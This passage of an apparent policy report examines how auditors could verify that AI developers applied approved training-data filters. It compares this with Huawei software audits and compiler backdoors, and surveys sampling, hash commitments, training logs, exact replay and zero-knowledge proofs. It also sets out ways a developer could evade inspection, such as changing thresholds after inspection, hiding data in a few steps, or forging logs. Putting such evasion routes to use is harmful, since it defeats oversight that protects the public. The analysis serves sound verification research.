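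The source code of the password program and the compiler is now clean, so reading it will not reveal the alterations. But the compiler's binary still contains them and passes them on to every new version. If the supplier and the inspectors both use this compiler, they will get the same compromised binary, and their comparison will find no difference. A trusted build made with it would be compromised too. Microsoft's source hashes would not expose the problem, because they would correctly show that the compiler had read exactly the files that the reviewers approved.

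David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, worked out a way to detect this, which he called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. The inspectors need the source code of the suspect compiler, here called A, and an unrelated compiler, T. They then take these steps:

1. They compile A's source code with T. The result, A1, has different bytes from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But it should behave as A's source code specifies.
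2. They compile A's source code again, this time with A1, and get A2.
3. They compare A2 with the original A, byte for byte.

If A has not been altered, A and A1 are two translations of the same program and should give the same output from the same input. So if A's makers compiled it with an earlier copy of itself, A2 should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's alterations, A2 will lack them, so the two files will differ.

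T only has to be free of any alteration that would reproduce the one in A. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in matching ways, and the inspectors could repeat it with a third compiler. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed one that had been deliberately altered. When he tested tcc, a small C compiler, the files at first differed because of ordinary bugs, much as Huawei's builds had differed for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

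The method also needs a compiler that gives the same output every time, which some of Huawei's tools did not do. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which someone still has to read. For most inspectors this is probably the last gap to close, because an attacker inside a supplier as disorderly as Huawei could have hidden a flaw in the product's own code far more easily.

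### Checking afterwards or controlling the build

A reviewer who checks afterwards that the software in use matches the reviewed source code needs a build that gives the same result each time. If the supplier has one, the check is easy to repeat, and people who distrust each other can each run it themselves. Without one, a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the source code was different. Reviewers who control the build from the start do not need it to be repeatable, but they have to take part in it, and everyone else has to rely on their account. The two approaches work well together, because if one laboratory's official build is reproducible, another with access to the source code can check it.

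Britain chose to check afterwards, with a supplier whose builds it did not control and could not repeat. It might instead have required operators to install only software that the centre had compiled. But the centre had no complete source code before 2017, and some products might not have compiled on a clean machine. Even with those problems solved, someone would have had to take responsibility if a version built by the centre brought down a network, a kind of liability that had worried Kim Darroch in 2013.

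Requiring a controlled build would have exposed the missing code and the disorderly machines immediately, because the centre could not have released a product until Huawei fixed them. Britain instead let Huawei keep supplying its own binaries while the inspectors tried to match them. Checking afterwards is even harder when a process costs too much to repeat, as with training a large AI model, so a reviewer has to rely mainly on controlling the process or on trustworthy records made during it.

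## Where could an audited data filter and the real training data come apart?

Even without deceit, the filter that inspectors approve can fail to shape the model at any stage between the raw corpus and the release. Engineers may change a threshold, reuse an old copy of the data or add a new source after the filter has run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they filter their training data, but there is no public sign that anyone outside them has checked how. Several of the likely failures resemble faults the centre found at Huawei. The main differences are that a training run is far harder to repeat than a software build, and that rerunning a filter takes fairly little compute.

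### A filter with published details

The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2026 conference paper by O'Brien and colleagues, is a useful reference point because the team disclosed so much about it. The filter uses a word list to flag suspect documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. The team compiled the list with the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the classifier, a small model called ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 examples, some labelled by experts and some by a language model. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

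Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion, with extra scientific and instructional text, and the two versions of the filter differed only in the final phase:

| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | Word list only; 8.42% of documents removed | The same |
| Final phase | Word list only; 9.36% removed | Word list and classifier; 4.96% removed |

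In the final phase, then, the classifier returned almost half of the documents that the word list had caught.

O'Brien and colleagues' account is unusually open, but it is inconsistent about which documents go to the classifier. In one sentence they write that a document goes there if it contains "two or more" listed terms, and in another that it stays in the corpus unless it contains "more than two". A document with exactly two terms would go to the classifier under the first wording and straight into the corpus under the second. The team published its code, so a reader can find out which rule the program applied, but an inspector who approved only the written description would not know.

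The team also had to replace the text it removed. To compare the models fairly, it trained each on the same number of tokens, so it used some documents a second time when training the filtered models. In the weak version, the team filled the gaps in the final phase with documents that the word list had caught but the classifier had then approved. In the Anthropic experiments, Chen and colleagues instead drew their filtered corpus from a larger initial pool. Because a filtered corpus can include replacement text, inspectors need to know where that text came from and whether it went through the filter too.

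O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the usual multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, where guessing should score 25%. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

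### What the large developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, what method they used, or how they judged the result. The training-data sections of more recent documents give little more detail.

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its training, testing and safeguards. Two from September 2026 are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. Examples are Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*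 (2026) and, for the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). They describe filtering as follows:

| Document | Filtering described | Material named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card | "Deduplication and classification" | None |
| Anthropic, EU summary | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | Illegal content |
| OpenAI, system card | A "data processing pipeline" | Personal information |
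| OpenAI, EU summary | Filtering for "quality and safety" | Personal information, illegal content, sites known for copyright infringement |
| Google, EU summary | "Safety filtering" and quality filtering | Pornographic, violent and child sexual abuse material |

None of these descriptions mentions text about biological or chemical weapons. "Safety" and "classification" could well include it, but a reader cannot tell. Google's wording is also tentative. It writes in the summary that its processing "may" involve filtering harmful content, and in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* that it does this "on a case-by-case basis".

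OpenAI was more specific about an open-weight model it released in 2025. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company wrote that it had filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing an existing filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. This describes what the filter targeted, but not its rules, its threshold or how much it removed. Anthropic's most detailed account is by Chen and colleagues, who chose a threshold of 0.939 on their classifier's scale. They were reporting an experiment, and did not say that the filter had been applied to the training data of any released Claude model.

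Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It releases the same weights to the general public under the name Fable 5.1, with additional safeguards that block such requests. So any filtering of the training data did not keep this ability out of the model. The published text is consistent with a thorough but insufficient filter, a light filter, or no filter for this purpose.

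Outsiders have mostly studied the disclosures, not the filtering. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the EU summaries. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, which did much of this work, had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing. It complained that the published ones were very hard to find (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). California has a similar law, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies and found training data among the most opaque subjects.

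Better summaries would help copyright holders, for whom the EU rule was largely written, but a developer could complete one truthfully without giving any evidence that a particular filter had run. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes the related criticism that disclosure does not necessarily change what developers do. Anthropic hires outside evaluators but describes their job as testing versions of the model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter in this way, "and who knows if they do it".

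### From the raw corpus to the released model

Even after inspectors have read the word list, tested the classifier and approved the threshold, the filter's effect still has to last through a long series of steps. Most developers carry these out in roughly this order: they collect a raw corpus, filter it, store the result, mix it with other data, convert it into tokens, train the model, train it further for particular purposes, and release it.

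**The raw corpus.** Large models learn from many sources, and the filter may cover only some of them. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists web pages, public datasets, licensed and private collections, users' conversations, text from physical books and other printed works, and data written by other models. Different teams may prepare these sources at different times. A licensed archive of scientific papers could easily arrive after the filter has run, and engineers might assume that material from a reputable publisher needs no safety check.

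An invented example shows how much this could matter. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents in a collection of web pages and, for simplicity, removes nothing else. The developer then adds an archive that has not been through the filter, and includes each paper four times because the papers are of high quality:

| Source | Documents | Hazardous at first | Hazardous after filtering | Copies used | Hazardous documents in training |
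|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 100 million | 200,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Archive | 1 million | 30,000 | 30,000 (not filtered) | 4 | 120,000 |

Although the filter works exactly as the inspectors approved it, the model is trained on 130,000 hazardous documents, 13 times as many as they would expect from examining the filter and the web pages.

Anthropic had a comparable gap in a different kind of safeguard, the classifiers that check conversations with its finished models, rather than training data, and block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that these classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. The case shows that a company can build a safeguard, take it seriously and still leave one route around it for eleven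 months.

An engineer may change the filter's threshold after the inspection. If chemists on the staff complain that the model has become bad at ordinary chemistry, someone might raise the threshold from 0.939 to 0.97, so a document that scored 0.95 would now stay in. This small edit to a settings file may be sensible. A filter can also miss documents because of their form. A word list containing "pathogen" will not recognise "pathogcn", a plausible error when a computer reads a scanned page, and a list of English terms is of little use on a paper in Korean. OpenAI used more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly through transcripts and captions, which would also need filtering.

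**The stored corpus.** Filtering takes time, so developers save the results and reuse them. They may also keep the unfiltered corpus for comparison, which anyone repeating the experiments above would need. If the two are stored in folders with similar names, a training program can read the wrong one without producing an error. A subtler mistake is to improve the filter in June and then train in July on a copy the old version produced in May.

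**Mixing and tokenising.** Developers decide how much of each source to use, then convert the text into tokens, which the computer stores as numbers. Converting trillions of words is slow, so engineers will want to do it only once. If they filter the text again but forget to reconvert it, the model will learn from the old version. Nobody is likely to notice by looking at the tokenised file, which is a long list of numbers, but a program can turn it back into text.

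Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce data for GPT-6 Astra, along with specialised internal and third-party models. Anthropic has used some models that it never released. A model trained on unfiltered text can put the information that a filter removed back into the new corpus in different words. A thorough check of the new corpus may therefore require finding out how the developer trained the older models, just as inspectors checking a compiler may have to ask which compiler built it.

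The effects of synthetic text are also hard to predict. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite their biology documents to make the facts wrong, expecting that training on the results would make their filtered models even less knowledgeable. Instead, the models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up. The team suspected that exposure to biology-like text had helped the models guess the answers without teaching them any facts. If so, an inspector looking only at the scores could have mistaken the increase for a gain in dangerous knowledge.

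**The training run.** A developer may start from the weights of an earlier model to save money, and filtering the new data will not remove what that model learned from its own training data. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of a prior model. Long runs also stop and restart, and engineers sometimes adjust the mixture of data partway through. If they restart with an outdated list of files, only part of the training will use the approved corpus.

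**Later training.** After the main run, developers train the model to follow instructions and do particular jobs. The data can include users' conversations, problems for the model to solve by trial and error, and material from specialists. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real work. Laboratory tasks would be an obvious addition, and they might never pass through a filter designed for web pages. Developers can also collect data late. OpenAI collected some for Astra as recently as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, and Anthropic was still collecting data for Claude Opus 5 in the month it was released.

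Training may continue after a model is released, and an inspection before the release would not cover data added later. Under the EU rules, a developer that further trains a model already on the market must update its training data summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

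A developer that wanted to deceive inspectors could use any of these routes. It might raise the filter's threshold after the inspectors left, or add a valuable but hazardous archive to the later training data. Either change would look like an innocent one, and the developer could explain it as a mistake if anyone found out.

### The resemblance to Huawei

Researchers who study training data do not seem to have drawn on Huawei's case, so the comparison is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence. The two cases are still fairly close, because in both a large organisation assembles a product from many parts with tools that keep changing.

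Banbury's inspectors worked for years with only some of the code that went into Huawei's products. AI inspectors might also receive only part of a training corpus, and the developer could have legitimate reasons. Its contracts with publishers might forbid it to share their archives, and its privacy terms might forbid it to share users' conversations. In 2013 Kim Darroch saw a similar obstacle in Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers.

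Missing data would be harder to detect than missing code was at Huawei. Missing code usually breaks a build, but a training run on nine-tenths of a corpus still works, so inspectors who did a small run of their own would see no sign of the gap. The published totals are too vague to help, since OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the highest band for text on the EU form, which covers anything over 10 trillion tokens.

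The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that Huawei also had components with the same version number but significantly different contents. An engineer creates the same problem by changing a filter's threshold, or adding an archive to a corpus, without changing the name. Public model names are also imprecise. OpenAI applies its summary for GPT-6 Astra to every later release of the model, and Google notes that it may update its Gemini 3 models after their stated knowledge cut-off date.

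Labels can mislead in another way. Huawei's programmers had given a safe function's name to an unsafe one, so the source code looked safer than it was. Similarly, a company's "safety filter" might remove pornography and violence but leave virology in the training data. The name would be partly accurate, but an inspector concerned about weapons would be wrong to rely on it.

Old copies of filtered or tokenised data pose the same problem as the leftover files on Huawei's build machines. Engineers can follow the written procedure and still get a result that its author did not intend, because the result also depends on what earlier jobs left behind. A developer could reduce this risk through a form of configuration management, starting each run from a clean data store and recording where every file came from.

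Perhaps the most important parallel is that Huawei produced the eight verified builds as a special project. A developer that expects an inspection could likewise keep immaculate records for one model without changing how its other teams work. Records that the developer's own engineers rely on for every run would be more dependable evidence, because people tend to maintain records they use.

Disorder would also make cheating easier to hide, as it would have at Huawei. If a filter misses thousands of hazardous documents by accident, inspectors will struggle to identify the few hundred that somebody let through on purpose.

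### Where the comparison breaks down

At Banbury, the obvious test was to rebuild the product. An inspectorate could not do the same with a leading AI model, because it could not borrow enough processors to repeat the training. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 processors.

A second training run would probably not match the first, even on identical data, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can affect the last digit. On an ordinary computer, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it starts with the last two. In a large run, many processors combine their results, often in an order that varies, and each training step builds on the rounded numbers from the step before, so the final weights can differ.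 Some of Huawei's tools were unpredictable too, but engineers could replace them. Making a huge training run fully repeatable is possible in principle, but it can slow down the entire run.

When Huawei's source code proved misleading, the centre's staff counted function calls in the binary, but inspectors cannot count the virology papers in a model's training data by examining its weights. They can test the model, but the results are ambiguous. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions by only 2.9 percentage points. The researchers could detect this because they had trained a matching model on unfiltered data. Inspectors who have only the released model do not know what it would have scored without the filter.

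A low score may have a cause other than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues took a model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. On ordinary test questions it scored about the same as the filtered models, so an inspector could easily have concluded that its developer had used a filter. But when the team trained both kinds of model further on harmless encyclopedia text, the hazardous knowledge soon came back in the model with circuit breaking and not in the filtered ones. This is a promising clue for inspectors who have access to the weights, though the evidence comes from only one set of fairly small models.

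AI inspectors would be better off in other respects. If a developer keeps the data it used, inspectors can run the filter on it again. If the data has already been through that filter, the second pass should remove at most a few documents, those so close to the threshold that tiny rounding differences change the result. If it removes 300,000, the developer used a different filter, threshold or corpus.

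This takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. That share should be smaller for leading models, because training computation grows with the size of both the model and the corpus, while filtering computation grows only with the corpus if the developer keeps the same classifier. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, the classifier's share would drop to about 0.08%.

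Inspectors might not need to filter all the data. In the invented example, the final mixture contains about 103.8 million documents, counting each copy of an archive paper separately. The filter would have caught 95% of the hazardous papers in the archive, which appear in the mixture as 114,000 copies, or about one document in 910. A random sample of 5,000 documents would therefore have a 99.6% chance of containing at least one of them. A sample is less likely to catch a small, deliberate leak. Sampling also checks only the data inspectors receive, so they would need separate evidence that the training run used that data and nothing else.

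Small errors may also matter less in training data than in code. Four altered bytes could let anyone into a Huawei product, whereas four hazardous documents among a hundred million would probably teach a model very little. Inspectors might therefore accept a close match between the approved data and the real data, though Banbury had to account for every difference. But nobody knows how close the match must be. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning far better than the protein models studied by Maiwald and colleagues, so a leak that would be harmless in one kind of model could undo the filter's effect in another.

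Finally, one training run can serve many products. Google names seven other models that it based on Gemini 3 Pro, from image generators to small, fast versions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Banbury's staff, by contrast, had to analyse five versions of one base station. One check of a main training run could cover a whole family of models, though a failure would also affect all of them.

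Inspectors would need to verify any claim that one model is based on another. Huawei claimed that its five base-station versions had a common origin, but the NCSC saw no evidence of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the older model's card for details of the training data. Inspectors would have to follow such references back to the original run and examine whatever data the developer added at each step.

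## Can a training run be tied to the data an auditor inspected?

Yes, at least for small models whose developers cooperate. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose main training run anyone can check. An outsider can repeat any step on one ordinary computer and compare the result, bit for bit, with the published record. Leading models are far larger, and comparable tests have stopped at about two billion weights. Cheaper checks work at any size but prove less:

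| Method | What a good result shows | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and refiltering | The stored data went through the approved filter | Under 1% of the training computation | The stored data |
| Commitment before training | Nobody has changed the data since a known date | Very little | A hash, and later the files |
| Checking the training record | The record fits the stated data | About 1% of the training computation | Data, weights and code |
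| Replaying steps | The replayed steps used exactly the stated data | Repeatable arithmetic, plus the replays | Data, weights, code and processors |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The whole calculation used the committed data | About 1,000 times the original computation | Only the proof |
| Secure hardware | The approved program ran | Slower running, and trust in the chip's maker | A signed report |
| Testing the finished model | The model has or lacks certain knowledge | Little | The model |

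### Sampling and refiltering the stored data

Suppose a fraction p of the documents in a corpus are hazardous. A document picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n such documents are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one hazardous document is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n has to equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and when p is small the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p.

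If inspectors check a random sample of about 3 million documents and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one document in a million is hazardous. A corpus of 10 billion documents could still contain up to 10,000 hazardous ones. Checking the sample at one document a minute would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, so a classifier would have to screen it first. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless document in every thousand, people would still have about 3,000 to read.

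Sampling finds large mistakes more reliably than small ones. In the earlier invented example, a sample of 5,000 documents was enough to find the unfiltered archive. To find small mistakes, inspectors can rerun the approved filter over the whole corpus and count exactly how many documents it should have removed but did not.

Rerunning the filter cannot reveal the hazardous documents it misses. If it catches 95% of them, the other 5% will pass through again. To estimate how many remain, inspectors need experts or a better classifier to judge a random sample of the documents that passed.

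For both checks, inspectors need confidential access to the stored data, and neither check shows that the developer trained on it.

### Fixing the data before training

A cryptographic commitment prevents the developer from changing the data after the inspection without anyone noticing. Before training, the developer hashes the data, the filter's code and the settings, and gives the result to the inspectors or publishes it. The usual method is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Here is one for four files:

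```
                      root = hash(P + Q)
                     /                  \
         P = hash(a + b)              Q = hash(c + d)
          /          \                 /          \
   a = hash of    b = hash of    c = hash of    d = hash of
   web pages      archive        filter code    settings
```

The developer discloses only the root, which is 64 characters long. If an engineer later raises the filter's threshold from 0.939 to 0.97, the settings file changes, and so do d, Q and the root. To prove that a settings file is the original, the developer shows the inspectors that file, c and P. They calculate d from the file, Q from c and d, and the root from P and Q. If their root matches the one they received before training, the file is the original, and they have not had to see the other three files.

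This remains practical for a huge corpus. A tree with 10 billion documents has 34 levels, so the developer can prove that any one document belongs to it with 34 hashes, about a kilobyte of data. Inspectors should choose their sample only after receiving the root, so that nobody can clean up the chosen documents first.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a commitment of this kind that covers the dataset, the model's design, its starting weights and a hash of the data filter. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that list the data versions, code, software and settings used to produce a model and include a hash of the model file. A customer can use the hash to confirm that the statement belongs to the file it downloaded.

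A signed statement about training data can still be false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that links a hash tree of document identifiers to the finished weights. An auditor would recalculate the hashes and check that the entries agree with each other, but would not repeat any of the training. A developer could therefore write a consistent ledger for data it never used. The identifiers must also be hashes of the documents' text, or someone could change the text and keep the identifier.

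### Checking the training record

Developers already save checkpoints, copies of a model's weights, at intervals during training. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that developers also log which data they used between one checkpoint and the next. A verifier would choose some of these intervals, retrain from the earlier checkpoint on the logged data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. The method was meant to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check training that a developer had outsourced to other people's computers.

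Two computers rarely produce exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept small differences. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition for a valid log, which must hold for every logged stretch i:

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the set of weights at checkpoint i, xᵢ is the data logged after it, and g is the training procedure. The function d measures the distance between the recorded weights and the recalculated ones, and ε is the largest distance the verifier will accept.

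Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model. But *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers forged logs with less work than that, and the forged logs passed the check.

Making training records expensive to forge is also not enough to verify a data filter. Someone who falsely claims to have trained a model wants to avoid paying for the training, but a developer hiding hazardous data has already paid for it and might spend more to conceal the data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore aimed for records that no one could forge with any feasible amount of computation, though they did not claim to have proved that theirs met this standard.

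They tested their methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of the 18,000 steps. Their main test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For each document, they calculated

memorisation = average loss on unused text − loss on this document

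where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If this number jumps between two checkpoints, the developer probably trained on the document in between. The team's new tests, applied to 1% of the data, added about 1.3% to the cost of training.

The memorisation test was good at detecting missing data. When the researchers secretly left out as little as 5% of the data for one stretch of training, the results differed consistently from those of honest training. But the test could not detect added data, because a verifier cannot test a document it does not know about. In one experiment, the researchers added code amounting to 5% of the data in a single stretch. The test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved suspiciously far, and retraining that stretch confirmed that the logged data did not explain the change. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that a modest addition in only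 a few stretches would escape all their checks.

This is a serious weakness for checking filters, where added data is the main concern. But someone inspecting a filter has a list of the documents it removed, which the researchers did not assume. Inspectors could run the memorisation test on those documents at each checkpoint. If engineers had used the unfiltered corpus by mistake, the removed documents would show the same jump as the approved ones. The test would still miss an archive the inspectors had never seen.

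Choi and colleagues also found a way to stop a developer from inventing a dataset afterwards to fit a finished model. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes to a random number r and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(d₁) + H(d₂) + … + H(dₙ) + r)

In this formula, H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and the plus signs mean joining the pieces end to end. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer changes one character in one document, the order becomes completely different and no longer matches the checkpoints. This method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the developer does not know the data in advance.

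In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step instead of every thousandth. A program running beside the training hashes each batch of data and a compressed version of the weights. It adds the hashes to a chain in which every entry depends on the one before, so nobody can replace an entry without changing all the later ones. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps during training. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model, which they split between processors, took at most 19% longer with the system running. The system almost always detected undeclared text spread evenly through a run at the levels that earlier studies had found could corrupt a model.

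Data added in only a few training steps is harder to catch. By the 3/p rule, an auditor who checks 1% of steps has a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsifies about 300 steps, but only a 1% chance if the developer falsifies one. A step in the GPT-2 experiment covered 491,520 tokens, enough for almost 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, so a developer could hide hundreds of hazardous documents in one step with little risk of detection. It is unclear how much a model would learn from them.

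The checking program also runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. This assumption may be adequate for their intended use, a public leaderboard for researchers, but it is optimistic when the developer is a large company with skilled engineers and a reason to cheat.

### Replaying steps exactly

Verifiers would not need a tolerance if two computers could produce identical weights. AI training mostly runs on GPUs, processors that do thousands of calculations at once. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains why different types of GPU produce different results. Rounding makes a total depend on the order of addition, and that order varies because GPUs with different numbers of computing units divide a long sum into different pieces.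 Delays in fetching numbers from memory also affect the order by changing which pieces finish first.

Their solution is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and then round off the unreliable ones. This usually gives both sides the same number, but not always. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the developer's GPU gives 2.4999 while the auditor's gives 2.5001. The developer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3, and the difference carries into every later calculation. The developer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down whenever a result falls close to a rounding boundary, and the auditor copies that choice. A result such as 2.1 needs no entry, because both sides will round it to 2.

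Srivastava and colleagues used this method to train an image model with 23 million weights and to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Each model's weights were identical across three types of Nvidia GPU.

The "verification game", which Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed in 2019 for checking calculations that take a lot of computing power, has been adapted to settle disputes over training runs quickly. If the auditor's final weights differ from the developer's, the two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints from halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the first disagreement lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. They keep halving the remaining stretch, so with 1,024 checkpoints they need only ten comparisons to find where the results first diverged. A judge can then repeat that one stretch and decide who is right.

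The auditor in this scheme has to repeat the entire run, which would be unaffordable for a leading model. But exact arithmetic is just as useful when the auditor repeats only a sample of steps. Apart from rare hardware faults, any difference between the auditor's results and the record then means that the record is false, so a developer cannot hide changes within a tolerance.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn built their whole training run around this idea. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every kind of processor, and the order of the data does not depend on how many machines are used. They trained a model on 400 billion tokens in about 81,000 steps, which took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Replaying the whole run would be too expensive for any single auditor, so they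 want many volunteers to check different steps.

An exact replay can confirm the declared data and also rule out undeclared data. Each step has to start from the weights the previous step produced. If the developer had used even one extra document, the weights would almost certainly differ, and anyone who replayed that step would get a different hash from the developer's.

Auditors also need to check the starting weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data before training on the approved data. Auditors can rule this out by recreating the starting weights from an agreed random seed.

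The main drawback of Gensyn's approach was that training took about five times as long as with ordinary software, partly because results had to match on everything from data-centre GPUs to Apple laptops. Auditors who use the same type of processor as the developer don't need results to match across different hardware, so the slowdown can be smaller. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making a seven-billion-weight model's training repeatable on eight H100s added 1.6% to 8.2% to the running time, though some ways of dividing a larger model between processors are still much slower.

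Other recent work suggests that the overhead of making training reproducible is becoming a weaker objection. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model fully repeatable. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a method that gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and is often faster than training in a common 16-bit format because it uses numbers with fewer digits. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, without changing the training software.

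Replaying a large sample of a leading model's training would still take a lot of computing power. OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors for GPT-6 Astra, so replaying 1% of a run that size would occupy 1,000 processors for as long as the original took. Inspectors would also need the data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could do the replays on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so that inspectors have to repeat only short stretches themselves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes replaying random samples on several different trusted machines that are cut off from outside networks.

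Inspectors could also collect evidence that the developer did not produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the information that enters or leaves a data centre. If an undeclared archive arrived halfway through a run, the inspectors could then ask what it was for.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

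A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince inspectors that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing proofs of training cover the whole process, from the committed data and a random seed to the final model. Inspectors would not have to replay the training or trust the developer's machines.

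*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck lets the developer prove the total of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the developer's answer halves the number of terms left to check. After the last round, the verifier needs to check only one value against the committed data. A developer that began with a false total would almost certainly fail, because it could not predict the random numbers.

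Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes far longer. The largest model in Xia and colleagues' survey of training proofs has 13 billion weights, and its proof covers only one step of a light form of fine-tuning, in which the original weights stay fixed and the developer trains a small addition to them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the method used for this proof. Each proof took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself.

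Proving as many steps as the Gensyn run contained would take 233 days at 249 seconds a step. Proving the Gensyn run itself would take much longer, because its steps changed every weight and most of them covered more than four million tokens.

Proofs of full training have involved much smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) introduced one of the earliest proof systems for deep learning. Liu and Sharma say it takes less than a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a proof of the central calculation in training for a model with even a million weights. This is hard to reconcile with their own statement that zkDL handles tens of millions.

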